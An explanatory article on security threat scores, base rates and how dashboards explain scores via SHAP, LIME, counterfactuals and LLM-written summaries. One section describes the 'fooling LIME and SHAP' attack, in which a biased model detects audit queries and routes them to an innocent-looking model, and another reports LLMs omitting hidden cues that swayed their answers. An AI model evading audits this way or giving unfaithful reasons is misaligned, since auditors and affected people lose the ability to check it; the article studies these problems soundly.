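# Explaining threat scores to users: dashboards, uncertainty estimates and their limits in high-stakes security decisions

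## What is a threat score, and who acts on it?

A threat score is a number or grade that a computer system assigns to an event, account or person as an estimate of the danger involved. Security teams use them to sort alerts from their monitoring software. Banks score card payments for fraud, border agencies score passengers, and some police forces and courts score people for the risk that they will offend. The score usually appears on a dashboard, a screen that lists the scored cases and often gives some reasons beside each one. A person then decides whether to block, search, refuse, detain or do nothing, usually without knowing how the software calculated the score.

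Threat scores are easy to misread, and the reasons behind a score are of little use to someone who has misread it. A "7 out of 10" may be a rank (this case scores above 70% of the others), a severity grade (the damage would be serious if it happened), a probability, or a recommendation expressed as a number.

### One number, four meanings

Software vulnerabilities are a good example because several systems publish scores for the same ones. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could exploit, and each published vulnerability gets an identifier called a CVE. There are far more vulnerabilities than any organisation can fix, so defenders rely on scores to decide which to fix first.

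The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) grades severity from 0 to 10. Its current version is 4.0, released in November 2023 by FIRST, a non-profit association of incident-response teams. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the base score reflects the fixed characteristics of a flaw and assumes a reasonable worst case. The older version 3.1 remains in wide use and has simpler arithmetic. For a flaw whose effects stay within one security domain, Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, set it out roughly like this:

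- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction
- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)], where C, I and A stand for the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability
- Base score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 (and 0 if there is no impact)

These lines do not count actual attacks. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) states in *Vulnerability Metrics* that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." According to the same page, when a vendor announces a flaw but gives no details, NVD staff assume the worst case and score it 10.0. The highest possible score can therefore mean either that a flaw is catastrophic or that the vendor has not published details about it.

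The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), also a FIRST project, estimates the probability of observing any attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days, according to FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The attempt could happen anywhere, so a score of 10% does not mean a 10% chance of a break-in on the reader's own network. The estimate also leaves out local defences and the size of the damage. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives 15 June 2026 as the release date of version 5, the current version, and mentions better calibration (the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies) among the changes.

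Probabilities can be combined across vulnerabilities in a way that CVSS severity grades cannot. If a laptop has ten vulnerabilities, each with an independent 10% chance that attackers will try to exploit it somewhere within the month, the chance that they will try to exploit at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

EPSS also gives each vulnerability a percentile rank, which readers can easily confuse with the probability. Romanosky and Jacobs, in *Probability, Percentiles, and Binning*, report that in March 2022 a vulnerability with a 10% probability stood at about the 88th percentile of all those scored. The same vulnerability can therefore seem negligible by its probability but urgent by its percentile. The rank also depends on which vulnerabilities are compared, so an organisation that ranks only those in its own network will get different percentiles from the same probabilities. Romanosky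 and Jacobs recommend showing both figures, as in "15.3% (92nd)".

Some vendors put a rank on a ten-point scale, which makes it look like a CVSS score. Hellsten and colleagues describe IronMiner, a proprietary service of the defence company Lockheed Martin, in which a score of 7.0 means that a flaw is more likely to be under active exploitation than 70% of all CVEs. A CVSS score of 7.0 means "High" severity. The two scores are almost unrelated, but an analyst may see them on the same screen.

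Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) recommends an action instead of giving a number. In the version that the US cybersecurity agency CISA uses, an assessor answers four questions: whether attackers already exploit the flaw, how much control it would give them, whether they could automate the attack, and how much harm it would do to the organisation's mission and to the public. A decision tree turns the answers into one of four labels: Track, Track*, Attend or Act. Such a recommendation has somebody's priorities built into it. CERT/CC's *EPSS Quantile Binning as an SSVC Amplifier* illustrates this with a toy rule that moves a flaw up by one or two levels if its EPSS rank is above the median. CERT/CC warns that the rule could move up half of all vulnerabilities.

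In practice the systems disagree widely. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, applied CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index to 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities from 2024. Only five appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. CVSS put more than half of the vulnerabilities in its three highest occupied score bands, whereas EPSS put four in its own. Some disagreement is to be expected because the systems measure different things, and it does not prove any of them wrong. But a dashboard that shows only "risk: 8.1" leaves out what users most need to know about the number, which is what it measures.

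### From raw events to a human decision

More people handle the scores for live events. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes the path of an alert at Sophos, a security company that runs a security operations centre (SOC) for many client organisations. A SOC is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems and handles security alerts.

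One of the sample alerts for the AACT model is titled "Unfamiliar sign-in properties". It begins as telemetry, the raw log records of someone signing in to an account. A detection rule matches those records and creates an alert with the client's number, the accounts or machines involved and a hard-coded severity of 0.75. Other software removes duplicates and applies filters. The model then looks up how analysts handled similar alerts, both recently and over a longer period, and how rare this one is for the client. It uses these features to compute a score for each action an analyst might take. If the score for "malicious" falls below a threshold, the system can close the alert before anybody sees it. Otherwise the alert joins a ranked queue, where an analyst either opens an investigation or closes the alert. That choice feeds back into the features for later alerts.

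This alert's 0.75 is a severity grade fixed in advance, while the model's score estimates what an analyst would do. That is close to estimating whether an attack is under way, but it isn't the same, because if analysts habitually dismiss some kind of attack, the model will learn to dismiss it too. Over six months and about 3.1 million alerts, the system cut the number shown to analysts by 61%, with a false negative rate of 1.36%. A false negative is a real threat that a system marks as harmless, and a false positive is a harmless case that it marks as a threat.

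### Three readers with different questions

Suppose the sign-in alert reaches the queue and the analyst locks the account. At least three people may now want an explanation.

Before acting on an alert, an analyst needs to know whether it is real and what to do about it in the next few minutes. A border officer with a flagged passenger at the desk is in the same position. Even within a security operations center (SOC), the information an analyst needs depends on their job. Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, distinguish tier-1 analysts, who check and escalate alerts, from tier-2 analysts, who investigate incidents, and tier-3 analysts, who hunt for threats that no rule has caught. They suggest a short summary for tier 1 and the technical detail for tier 3.

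A supervisor or auditor later asks whether the decision had good grounds and whether the system generally flags the right cases. Someone who can answer the analyst's question may not be able to answer these. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave twelve analysts at a European SOC six cases from their own workplace. The analysts judged correctly whether the alarm was true or false in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations identified the actual cause. The sample is small, but the gap is wide, and analysts have to justify themselves to customers when a decision goes wrong.

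The flagged person, here the employee who can no longer sign in, needs a different explanation, one that covers why they were flagged, what information was used, and how to get a mistake corrected. A list of log fields that is enough for a tier-3 analyst doesn't help someone who was just travelling with a new laptop.

### Why most alerts can be false when the detector is good

All three readers need to know how often a flagged case is a real threat, and intuition is a poor guide here. Take 10,000 events, of which 10 are malicious. The base rate, meaning the share of real threats among all the cases scored, is 0.1%. Let a detector catch 99% of the threats and wrongly flag 1% of the harmless events. The expected counts are:

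| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9.9 | 99.9 | 109.8 |
| No alert | 0.1 | 9,890.1 | 9,890.2 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The detector raises about 110 alerts, and 9.9 ÷ 109.8, or about 9%, are real. Someone who hears "99% detection" and concludes that an alert is 99% certain has swapped two different questions: how often a threat triggers an alert, and how often an alert indicates a threat. Bayes' rule connects the two, and the base rate is part of the formula:

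P(threat | alert) = (0.99 × 0.001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

Axelsson (1999) concluded in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system. In the example, even if the detector caught all 10 threats, a 1% false alarm rate would mean that only about 9% of alerts were real. Cutting that rate to 0.1% would raise the share to about 50%.

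Real base rates can be even lower. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 from the SOC of a US supercomputing centre. The centre's monitoring tool raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day for a team of nine, and about 0.01% were connected to a successful attack. If a second detector as good as the one above screened those alerts, only about 1% of the ones it flagged would be connected to a successful attack. The centre runs an unusually open research network, so a bank's figures would differ.

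Yang and colleagues also found that "false" alerts include several kinds of case. At least 27% of the alerts came from real attacks that failed. Another 49% were what SOC staff call benign triggers, where the rule fired correctly but the activity had a legitimate business reason. Analysts often refuse to call these false positives because the rule worked as intended. But for someone deciding whether to lock an account, a benign trigger is still a harmless case marked as a threat. Despite the large number of network alerts, 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period could not be detected from them.

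### When is a probability high enough to act on?

A 9% chance of being real sounds like a reason to ignore an alert. Whether it is depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that the case is a real threat, C_FP the cost of acting on a harmless case and C_FN the cost of missing a threat. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is cheaper when

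p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed threat does 50 times as much harm as a needless check, the threshold for checking an alert is 1/51, or about 2%. The 9% alert is well above it. Checking all 110 alerts would mean about 100 needless checks, while ignoring them would miss an expected 9.9 threats, which is as harmful as 495 needless checks. An analyst can therefore be right to check an alert that is probably false.

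The threshold depends on the action as well as the threat. If the harm of wrongly refusing someone entry to a country is 20 on the same scale, the threshold for refusal rises to 20/70, about 29%. The same 9% probability no longer justifies refusal, though it still justifies a second look at the passport. At the supercomputing centre, where about 1% of flagged alerts would be real, even a check would be justified only if a missed attack were roughly a hundred times as harmful as an unnecessary check.

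This simplified rule assumes that a check always stops a real threat and that there are enough staff to act on every case above the threshold. It also needs a probability, so a CVSS grade of 7 or a rank in the 88th percentile cannot be used in the formula. Even so, it helps people avoid treating 50% as the default threshold. Koscinski and colleagues criticise EPSS because fewer than 20% of the vulnerabilities that were later exploited had ever scored above 50% beforehand. This matters less to a defender whose threshold is 2%, because a score of 10% would already have been a reason to patch. A more serious problem, which Hellsten and colleagues cite from the same study, is that more than 22% of the exploited vulnerabilities had no EPSS score before they were exploited.

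### Overreliance and underreliance

One of the two ways people can go wrong with a score is overreliance, which means following a system when it is wrong. For example, a tier-1 analyst might see a low score on the unfamiliar sign-in, close the alert without opening the logs, and leave an intruder inside the account. Rastogi and colleagues worry that an authoritative-looking explanation could lead junior staff who do not fully understand it to trust the system blindly.

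Underreliance means rejecting a system when it is right. Yang and colleagues give the example of the data breach at the US retailer Target, where the SOC did not heed alerts that security tools had raised in advance. If nine alerts in ten are false, someone who dismisses them all will be right nine times in ten and will learn that dismissing them is safe. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is expensive when real intruders are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

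Neither term fits every mistaken outcome. An analyst who checks a 9% alert and finds nothing has not over-relied on the score, because a 9% score warrants a check. Locking the account because of that alert alone would be overreliance if the alert turned out to be false.

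## How does a dashboard turn a score into reasons, and are they the model's own?

A dashboard can justify a score by listing the rules that matched, dividing the score among the inputs, or describing a change that would have lowered it. It can also show similar past cases, highlight part of a graph of events, or display a paragraph of text. Each explanation answers a different question about the score, and some come from separate software that was not used to calculate it.

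Take a single login alert. Someone signs in to an employee's account at 3 a.m., from a country and a device that the account has never used before. The detector scores logins from 0 to 100 and raises an alert at 70:

| Signals present | Score | Alert? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | No |
| New country only | 30 | No |
| New device only | 20 | No |
| New country and new device | 80 | Yes |

The hour never changes the score, so this login gets 80. Together the two signals add 70 points to the starting 10, although on their own they add only 20 and 10. The table can describe this detector completely only because the detector is so small. A real detector may have hundreds of inputs, and any explanation of it has to leave something out.

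### Matched rules and points

Some detectors add up points from rules that people wrote. The login detector could start at 10, add 20 for a new country, 10 for a new device, and another 40 if both occur. The dashboard then lists the lines that applied, which sum to 80. This list is the calculation itself, so it cannot misrepresent how the score was produced. If the dashboard shows only the names of the matched rules ("new country, new device"), the analyst can't see that the combination adds more points than the two signals do separately.

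Even a complete list doesn't show that the points are well chosen. Somebody picked the 40, perhaps years ago, and the analyst can't tell from the number whether it still fits the attacks the company faces.

Many detectors learn from data, for example by combining hundreds of decision trees, and nobody can read the resulting model as a list of rules. For these detectors, dashboards often show an attribution, which divides the score among the inputs.

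### Shapley values and LIME

The best-known attribution comes from a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint effort among those who took part. A family of methods called SHAP applies it to models. The inputs, or features, take the place of the participants, and the score takes the place of the proceeds. For a feature i, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, give the formula as

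φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here d is the number of features, S runs over every group of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. In practice this means adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, noting how far the score rises when feature i joins, and taking the average. For the login:

- **Country:** in half of the orders it joins before the device and raises the score from 10 to 30 (+20). In the other half it joins after the device and raises the score from 20 to 80 (+60). The average is 40.
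- **Device:** it adds 10 before the country and 50 after it, so the average is 30.
- **Hour:** it adds nothing in any order, so its value is 0.

The starting score and the three values add up to 80, as the formula guarantees.

A bar chart of these values has a long bar for the country, a shorter one for the device and none for the hour. It does not show that the alert needed both signals. A reader who adds the country's 40 to the starting 10 would expect a login from a new country alone to score 50, but it scores 30. Both scores are below the alert threshold of 70, so the reader would correctly conclude that a new country alone doesn't raise an alert, but only by luck. If the threshold were 45, the same reader would wrongly conclude that it does. A different detector that always adds 40 points for a new country and 30 for a new device would produce the same chart.

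The number of possible groups of features doubles with every added feature, so software usually estimates Shapley values from a sample of groups. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that a method called TreeSHAP can calculate the values exactly for models made of decision trees. If a fraud system has to answer within milliseconds, its developers may instead train a second model to predict the Shapley values. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did this for eight versions of the formula, and the second model recovered between 63% and 90% of the top three features from a slower reference calculation, depending on the version. The bars on such a dashboard show estimates of Shapley values, which already simplify the model.

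LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) gets its numbers by imitation. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs each copy through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Copies that resemble the original count for more. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) express this as choosing the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(x′) × [ f(x′) − g(x′) ]² + Ω(g)

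where f is the real model, x′ is an altered copy, π(x′) measures how close the copy is to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for using many features.

Suppose each altered signal halves a copy's weight. Ignoring the penalty, the best fit for the login gives about 47 points to the country, 37 to the device and 0 to the hour. The fitted sum predicts a score of about 76 instead of 80, because separate effects cannot reproduce a bonus for the combination. If all copies count equally, the values for country and device fall to 40 and 30. If distant copies hardly count, those values approach 60 and 50. Somebody has to choose this weighting, and the analyst sees only the result. KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, minimises the same kind of error but takes its weights from Shapley's theory and forces the values to add up to the score.

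On real security data, the output can be less informative than the arithmetic suggests. Rastogi and colleagues illustrate what different methods would highlight in a log line that records a failed password for an invalid user called "admin". LIME would pick out the phrases about the failed password and the invalid user, and SHAP would attach numbers to the user name and the network address. An experienced analyst would notice these details anyway, so the highlights add only that they also affected the model's output.

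### What would have changed the result, and what happened last time

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. The login has two simple ones:

- From the usual country, the login would have scored 20 and raised no alert.
- From a known device, it would have scored 30 and raised no alert.

These two lines show that the alert needed both signals, which the bar chart does not show. They also suggest checking whether the device is really unknown. If the IT department confirms that it gave the employee this laptop yesterday, the detector would not have raised the alert had its records been up to date. That doesn't prove the login harmless, but it removes one of the two reasons for the alert.

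Counterfactuals don't show how much each input contributed to the score. With hundreds of inputs, there may also be thousands of changes that would cancel an alert, and the software has to choose which to show. Some will be useless, such as a suggestion that the account should have been five years older.

An attribution chart can't substitute for counterfactuals, although people often read it as a list of them. Sarpong and Commey found published papers claiming that a one-unit increase in a feature would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution. No standard attribution method supports that claim without strong extra assumptions. In the login example, removing the new country lowers the score by 60 points, but its bar is 40 points long.

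A dashboard can also show similar past cases. It might show that 17 of the last 20 logins with a new country and a new device belonged to travelling staff, and the other three involved stolen passwords. This helps the analyst judge whether the alert is real, but it usually doesn't explain why the score is 80, unless the model calculates its score from past cases. The triage model at Sophos, for example, takes earlier analysts' decisions on similar alerts as inputs, so displaying those decisions would reveal part of the calculation. If the dashboard looks up the cases afterwards with its own measure of similarity, they are useful context, but the model may not have used them.

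### Highlighted attack graphs

A suspicious login is often only the first step of an attack, and the reasons for an alert may lie in a chain of events. *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) explains alerts from KAIROS, a detector that works on a provenance graph, where the points are programs, files and network addresses. Each line between two points (an edge) is an event, such as a program reading a file. KAIROS learns to predict the type of each event from what came before, and gives a high anomaly score to events it predicts badly. It adds up these scores over 15-minute windows and raises an alert when a series of connected windows crosses a threshold.

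PROVEX starts work after the alert. It takes up to 25 of the most anomalous events in each window, searches for a small set of edges that is enough to keep the anomaly score high, and ranks those edges by importance from 0 to 1. Dhanuka and Rastogi tested it on a recorded attack from a 2018 exercise run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The top edge was a web server starting a command shell, with an importance of 0.85. They then deleted edges one at a time and ran the detector again:

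| Deleted edge | Change in anomaly score | Alert still raised? |
|---|---|---|
| Web server starts command shell | −78% | No |
| Command shell to a library file in a temporary folder | −52% | No |
| Command shell to an outside address | −41% | No |
| Two low-ranked edges, deleted separately | −3% and −1% | Yes |

The deletions work like counterfactuals for a graph, and they show that the alert depended on each of the three highlighted edges. Two overall measures support this. Deleting the highlighted edges lowered the model's output probability by 0.82, while keeping only those edges lowered it by 0.15.

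This is good evidence that the highlights matched what the detector was doing, although it comes from a single attack on a single machine. Dhanuka and Rastogi had not yet built the planned dashboard or tested it with analysts. They also found that one standard graph method could select different edges after a small change in its starting values, because several paths through the graph were equally good explanations. To address this, they averaged over many possible selections. Averaging also measures how uncertain each edge's importance is, but they left this measure out of the final output.

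In one window after the attack, KAIROS flagged maintenance activity that was rare but harmless. PROVEX correctly highlighted the edges that caused this false alert, so an analyst who took a convincing highlight as a sign of a real attack would have been misled.

### Text written by a language model

Charts take time to read, and many dashboards now add a summary written by a large language model (LLM), a model trained to produce text. It matters a great deal whether the LLM describes another model's score or explains its own verdict.

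*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system of the first type, which a bank's analysts use to find money mules, people whose accounts pass on stolen money. A model calculates the probability that an account belongs to a mule. SHAP divides this score among the features, and an LLM turns the ten largest values into a short text. At first the analysts saw only the SHAP chart, which they found slow to read because they had to know what each feature meant. One line gave +0.34 to a feature named "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum". The LLM described this as a sudden spike in money coming in compared with the account's longer-term pattern. Analysts reported that they could form a first hypothesis faster with the text than with the chart alone.

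In this arrangement the LLM has no influence on the score, and software can check its text against the SHAP table. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes such a check. A second LLM extracts each feature's rank, direction and value from the text, the software compares them with the table, and the first LLM corrects any mismatch. This catches a summary of the login alert that wrongly names the device as the main reason. It wouldn't necessarily catch one that adds "either signal would have been enough", because that claim could be wrong about the detector without contradicting anything in the SHAP table.

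An LLM can also read the raw evidence and produce both the verdict and the reasons, but then there is no table of values to check the reasons against. *MARS* (2026) describes a malware analysis system that partly addresses this. The LLM lists claims about a program, each with a category and a severity, and a fixed formula outside the LLM calculates the score from those two fields. Anyone who keeps the claims can repeat the calculation and see how each one affected the score. The calculation does not show whether the claims are true or why the LLM made them, and a second run may produce different claims.

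### One alert, several correct attributions

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what produced the score. For attributions, measuring this depends on choices that the chart doesn't display.

One choice is the baseline, the case the software compares this one with. The values of 40 and 30 come from comparing the login with one that shows no signals. Suppose the company has just given everybody a new laptop, so an ordinary login now comes from a new device. The comparison then starts at 20, the device contributes 0 and the country contributes 60. Both sets of values are correct. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on a baseline is a fault only if nobody states the baseline or if somebody presents the result as the only possible one. They cite work on another attribution method, Integrated Gradients, in which replacing a baseline of zeros with an average case reversed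 the sign of most features' contributions. A short caption on the login chart, such as "compared with a login from the usual country and a known device", would prevent most of the confusion.

Correlated features cause a harder problem. To calculate v(S), the software has to fill in values for the features outside S. One approach, which Sarpong and Commey call interventional, takes them from other cases without regard to how the features go together. Another, called conditional, uses values that are likely given the known features. Suppose that in the company's records only travellers log in at 3 a.m., so a login at that hour always comes from a new country, and every login from a new country happens at that hour. The hour then reveals the country. If both signals are rare and unrelated to new devices, the conditional version gives about 17 points to the country, 37 to the device and 17 to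 the hour. The hour gets credit although the detector ignores it, and the device overtakes the country.

| Method | Country | Device | Hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, compared with no signals | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| SHAP, compared with a new-device login | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP, conditional, hour and country always together | 17 | 37 | 17 |
| LIME, each altered signal halves the weight | 47 | 37 | 0 |

The conditional row is misleading for an auditor who wants to know what the software used, though it may be reasonable for an investigator interested in which facts go along with high scores. Sarpong and Commey recommend the interventional version as the default for tables of data, but it can test the model on combinations that never occur in this company, such as a 3 a.m. login from the usual country.

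A background set of past cases normally replaces the single baseline, which adds another source of variation. According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), the values for one case can change with the choice of background cases, the random sampling of feature groups, and the training of the model itself. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found that their eight versions fell into groups with similar results. Two versions that fill in absent features with values from past data agreed with each other, while one that uses a fixed baseline of zeros gave different results. None of the eight reliably improved fraud analysts' accuracy.

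The usual test of faithfulness removes the features with the largest attributions and measures how far the score drops, but it doesn't settle whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Removing the country from the login lowers the score by 60, while the country's Shapley value is 40, because the Shapley value is an average over two situations and the test covers only one of them. Sarpong and Commey report that popular tests of this kind agree only weakly with one another, so the explanation method that comes first on one test often comes last on another.

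### When methods and models disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, the best-known study of conflicting attributions, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 21 had often seen different methods explain the same prediction differently. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets, including one from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores US defendants for their risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite order for some defendants. Disagreement was worse on news texts, but LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well on images. In 86% of answers about how they chose between conflicting explanations, data scientists either followed an arbitrary preference or did not know what to do.

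Sarpong and Commey accept these results but interpret them differently. Many of the methods measure different quantities, so it would be strange if they agreed. The 40 and the 60 for the country in the login example don't conflict, because they have different baselines. Before treating disagreement as a defect, they suggest checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same baseline, treat absent features the same way and have taken enough samples. Any disagreement that remains is real. I find the argument mathematically convincing, but it is little help to an analyst whose dashboard doesn't disclose any of these settings.

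Newer work shows that the reasons depend on the model as well as the explanation method. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made the same prediction for the same case, in 93,510 comparisons across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of them, the models' top three features by SHAP differed in at least one place, and in 8.0% they had none in common. Repeating the exact SHAP calculation on one model gave identical values every time, so random sampling did not cause the differences. If a vendor replaces one kind of model with another, an alert's outcome could therefore stay the same while the reasons beside it change, and both sets of reasons could be faithful to their own model.

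Agreement between explanations doesn't prove that they are faithful to the model either. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested LIME and SHAP on groups of models that perform about equally well. Both methods identified the top features in most cases, but neither fully captured the direction in which changing a feature would move the prediction. On a wine-quality dataset, LIME named the same top feature for all 27 models and practically every input, so there was nothing to test by comparing the models.

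### Models built to look innocent

So far the errors have been accidental. Slack and colleagues showed in 2019 that somebody could also produce them on purpose. LIME and KernelSHAP learn about a model by feeding it altered cases, and many of these look unlike real ones. The attack uses this difference:

1. Build a biased model. For the COMPAS data, theirs predicted high risk for every African-American defendant and for nobody else.
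2. Build a harmless model that uses only an irrelevant feature.
3. Train a third model to distinguish real cases from artificially altered ones.
4. Send real cases to the biased model and altered ones to the harmless model.

The racist model scores every real defendant, but the explanation method mostly queries the harmless one. Slack and colleagues reported that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race as an important feature.

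*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this weakness by reproducing the COMPAS experiment. It also found a partial defence, since some combinations of LIME and SHAP detected the hidden bias substantially better than either method alone. Another defence is to query the model only with realistic cases. But *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that such deception remains possible even when the predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations and doesn't inspect the model. An authority buying a scoring system from a vendor that may be concealing bias should therefore ask for access to the model. It can also compare the scores of real people who differ in the suspect feature, which would have revealed the bias in the COMPAS example at once.

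### Do an LLM's reasons match its verdict?

When an LLM gives both a verdict and reasons, the reasons may be false, or they may be true but have little to do with the verdict. Tests often check for only one of these problems.

False reasons are the easier kind to find. *eX-NIDS* (2025) had GPT-4 and Llama 3 explain why a record of network traffic was malicious. With a basic prompt, both often gave incorrect explanations, some of which cited values that did not appear in the record. GPT-4 referred to features that were in the record almost every time, and Llama 3 did so about 80% of the time. Both models are now old. In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026), all the evidence the LLM cited was copied exactly from the input. The system required this copying, so the result shows that the quotations are genuine but not whether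 they determined the verdict.

*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) compared LLM explanations with descriptions of what the attackers had done. Another LLM judged the explanations, and average scores ranged from 3.79 to 4.64 out of 5. On a sample of 30 explanations, this judge was slightly stricter than two human raters. The scores cover only attacks that the models had caught, and they measure whether the text describes the attack correctly. An explanation can be correct without giving the model's reason for the alert. For example, an LLM could flag the login because of an odd character in the user name and then write an accurate paragraph about the new country.

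In older experiments recounted in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), Turpin and colleagues planted hidden cues that changed an LLM's answers, and its written reasoning often left the cues out. Chen and colleagues later found that newer reasoning models also seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced them. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives a reason to expect these omissions, which is that an LLM produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without separate information about how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation can also make the answers less accurate.

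The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For the login, the observer would see the verdict "malicious" and try to predict the verdict on the same login from a known device, first without the LLM's explanation and then with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

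gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from fields such as health and business. Five other LLMs acted as observers. Every model's explanations helped the observers, with gains between 11% and 37%. The gain is the share of errors removed, so a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% is a gain of 10 ÷ 30, or about 33%.

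The explanations therefore carry information, but much of it may not come from insight into the model's own workings. When the researchers substituted an explanation from a different LLM that had given the same answer, the gain was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points smaller. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. In 5% to 15% of cases, all five observers predicted wrongly after seeing the model's explanation. For instance, GPT-5.2 justified letting a car continue towards four men on the principle of not intervening, then chose to intervene when the men and women swapped places.

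Security data may behave differently from these yes-or-no questions about tables, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. An earlier security study, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025), checked whether the words in an email that drove a model's verdict also drove its explanation. Some models whose explanations matched their verdicts well were poor at recognising phishing, so a faithful explanation does not guarantee a good verdict. A security team can run Mayne and colleagues' test on its own alerts by changing the detail that the explanation names as decisive, resubmitting the case several times because answers vary between runs, and checking whether the verdict changes.

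### Models simple enough to read

These difficulties all arise because the explanation is separate from the model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) concludes that important decisions should rest on models that people can read directly. If an explanation matched a complex model everywhere, she argues, it would make the original unnecessary. If it matches 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong and the user cannot tell which. Even an explanation that matches every prediction can mislead, because it may use different information from the model. For example, a second model might use race to reproduce the predictions of a model that uses only age and criminal history. The explanation given to a defendant would then wrongly give race as the reason.

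Rudin also calls it a myth that accuracy necessarily requires complexity. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet a model with three rules about age and past crimes predicted rearrest equally well. Longer forms also lead to more typing errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. With a readable model, people can also see what is missing. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. For the login alert, the readable model is the four-line list of points, which shows the combination bonus that the SHAP chart hides.

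Critics reply, first, that complex models are often more accurate, as Krishna and colleagues note. The study of industrial control systems allows a rough comparison. Logistic regression, a simple weighted sum passed through a curve, was right 99.65% of the time, LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, 99.93%, and the LLM 98.22%. The LLM wrote the most readable reasons but made the most mistakes. The other two models caught every critical event, so all their mistakes were false alarms, and logistic regression made five times as many as LightGBM. The small gap in their accuracy seems to support Rudin, but when almost all events are harmless, it could mean five times as many needless alerts for the same number of real attacks.

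Rudin's claim is also strongest for tables of meaningful features, such as age or number of past crimes. Dhanuka and Rastogi tested PROVEX on a recording of 118,635 events, and it is much less obvious what a short list of rules for those events would look like. People can also miss a readable model's mistakes. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting errors. And an attacker who obtains the login rules learns that a stolen company laptop is enough to keep the score at 30.

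These replies don't justify using a complex model by default. Fraud, login and court scores mostly use tables of meaningful features, so an organisation can build the readable version first and count how many extra false alarms or missed threats it produces. If the difference is small, the simpler model removes the doubt about whether the reasons are genuine. If it is large, the organisation can still keep part of the calculation readable, as MARS does, by using a complex model to identify the signals and a published formula to turn them into the score.

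## What do security analysts need from an explanation?

A faithful explanation of the login alert shows the analyst why the detector gave it 80 points, but the analyst still has to work out whether somebody has stolen the employee's password. For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners in 2021 and 2022. Ten wanted explanations so they could judge whether a model was working correctly, and nine wanted to understand the event itself. Nobody mentioned a confidence figure, such as "90% malicious", as helping them understand an event.

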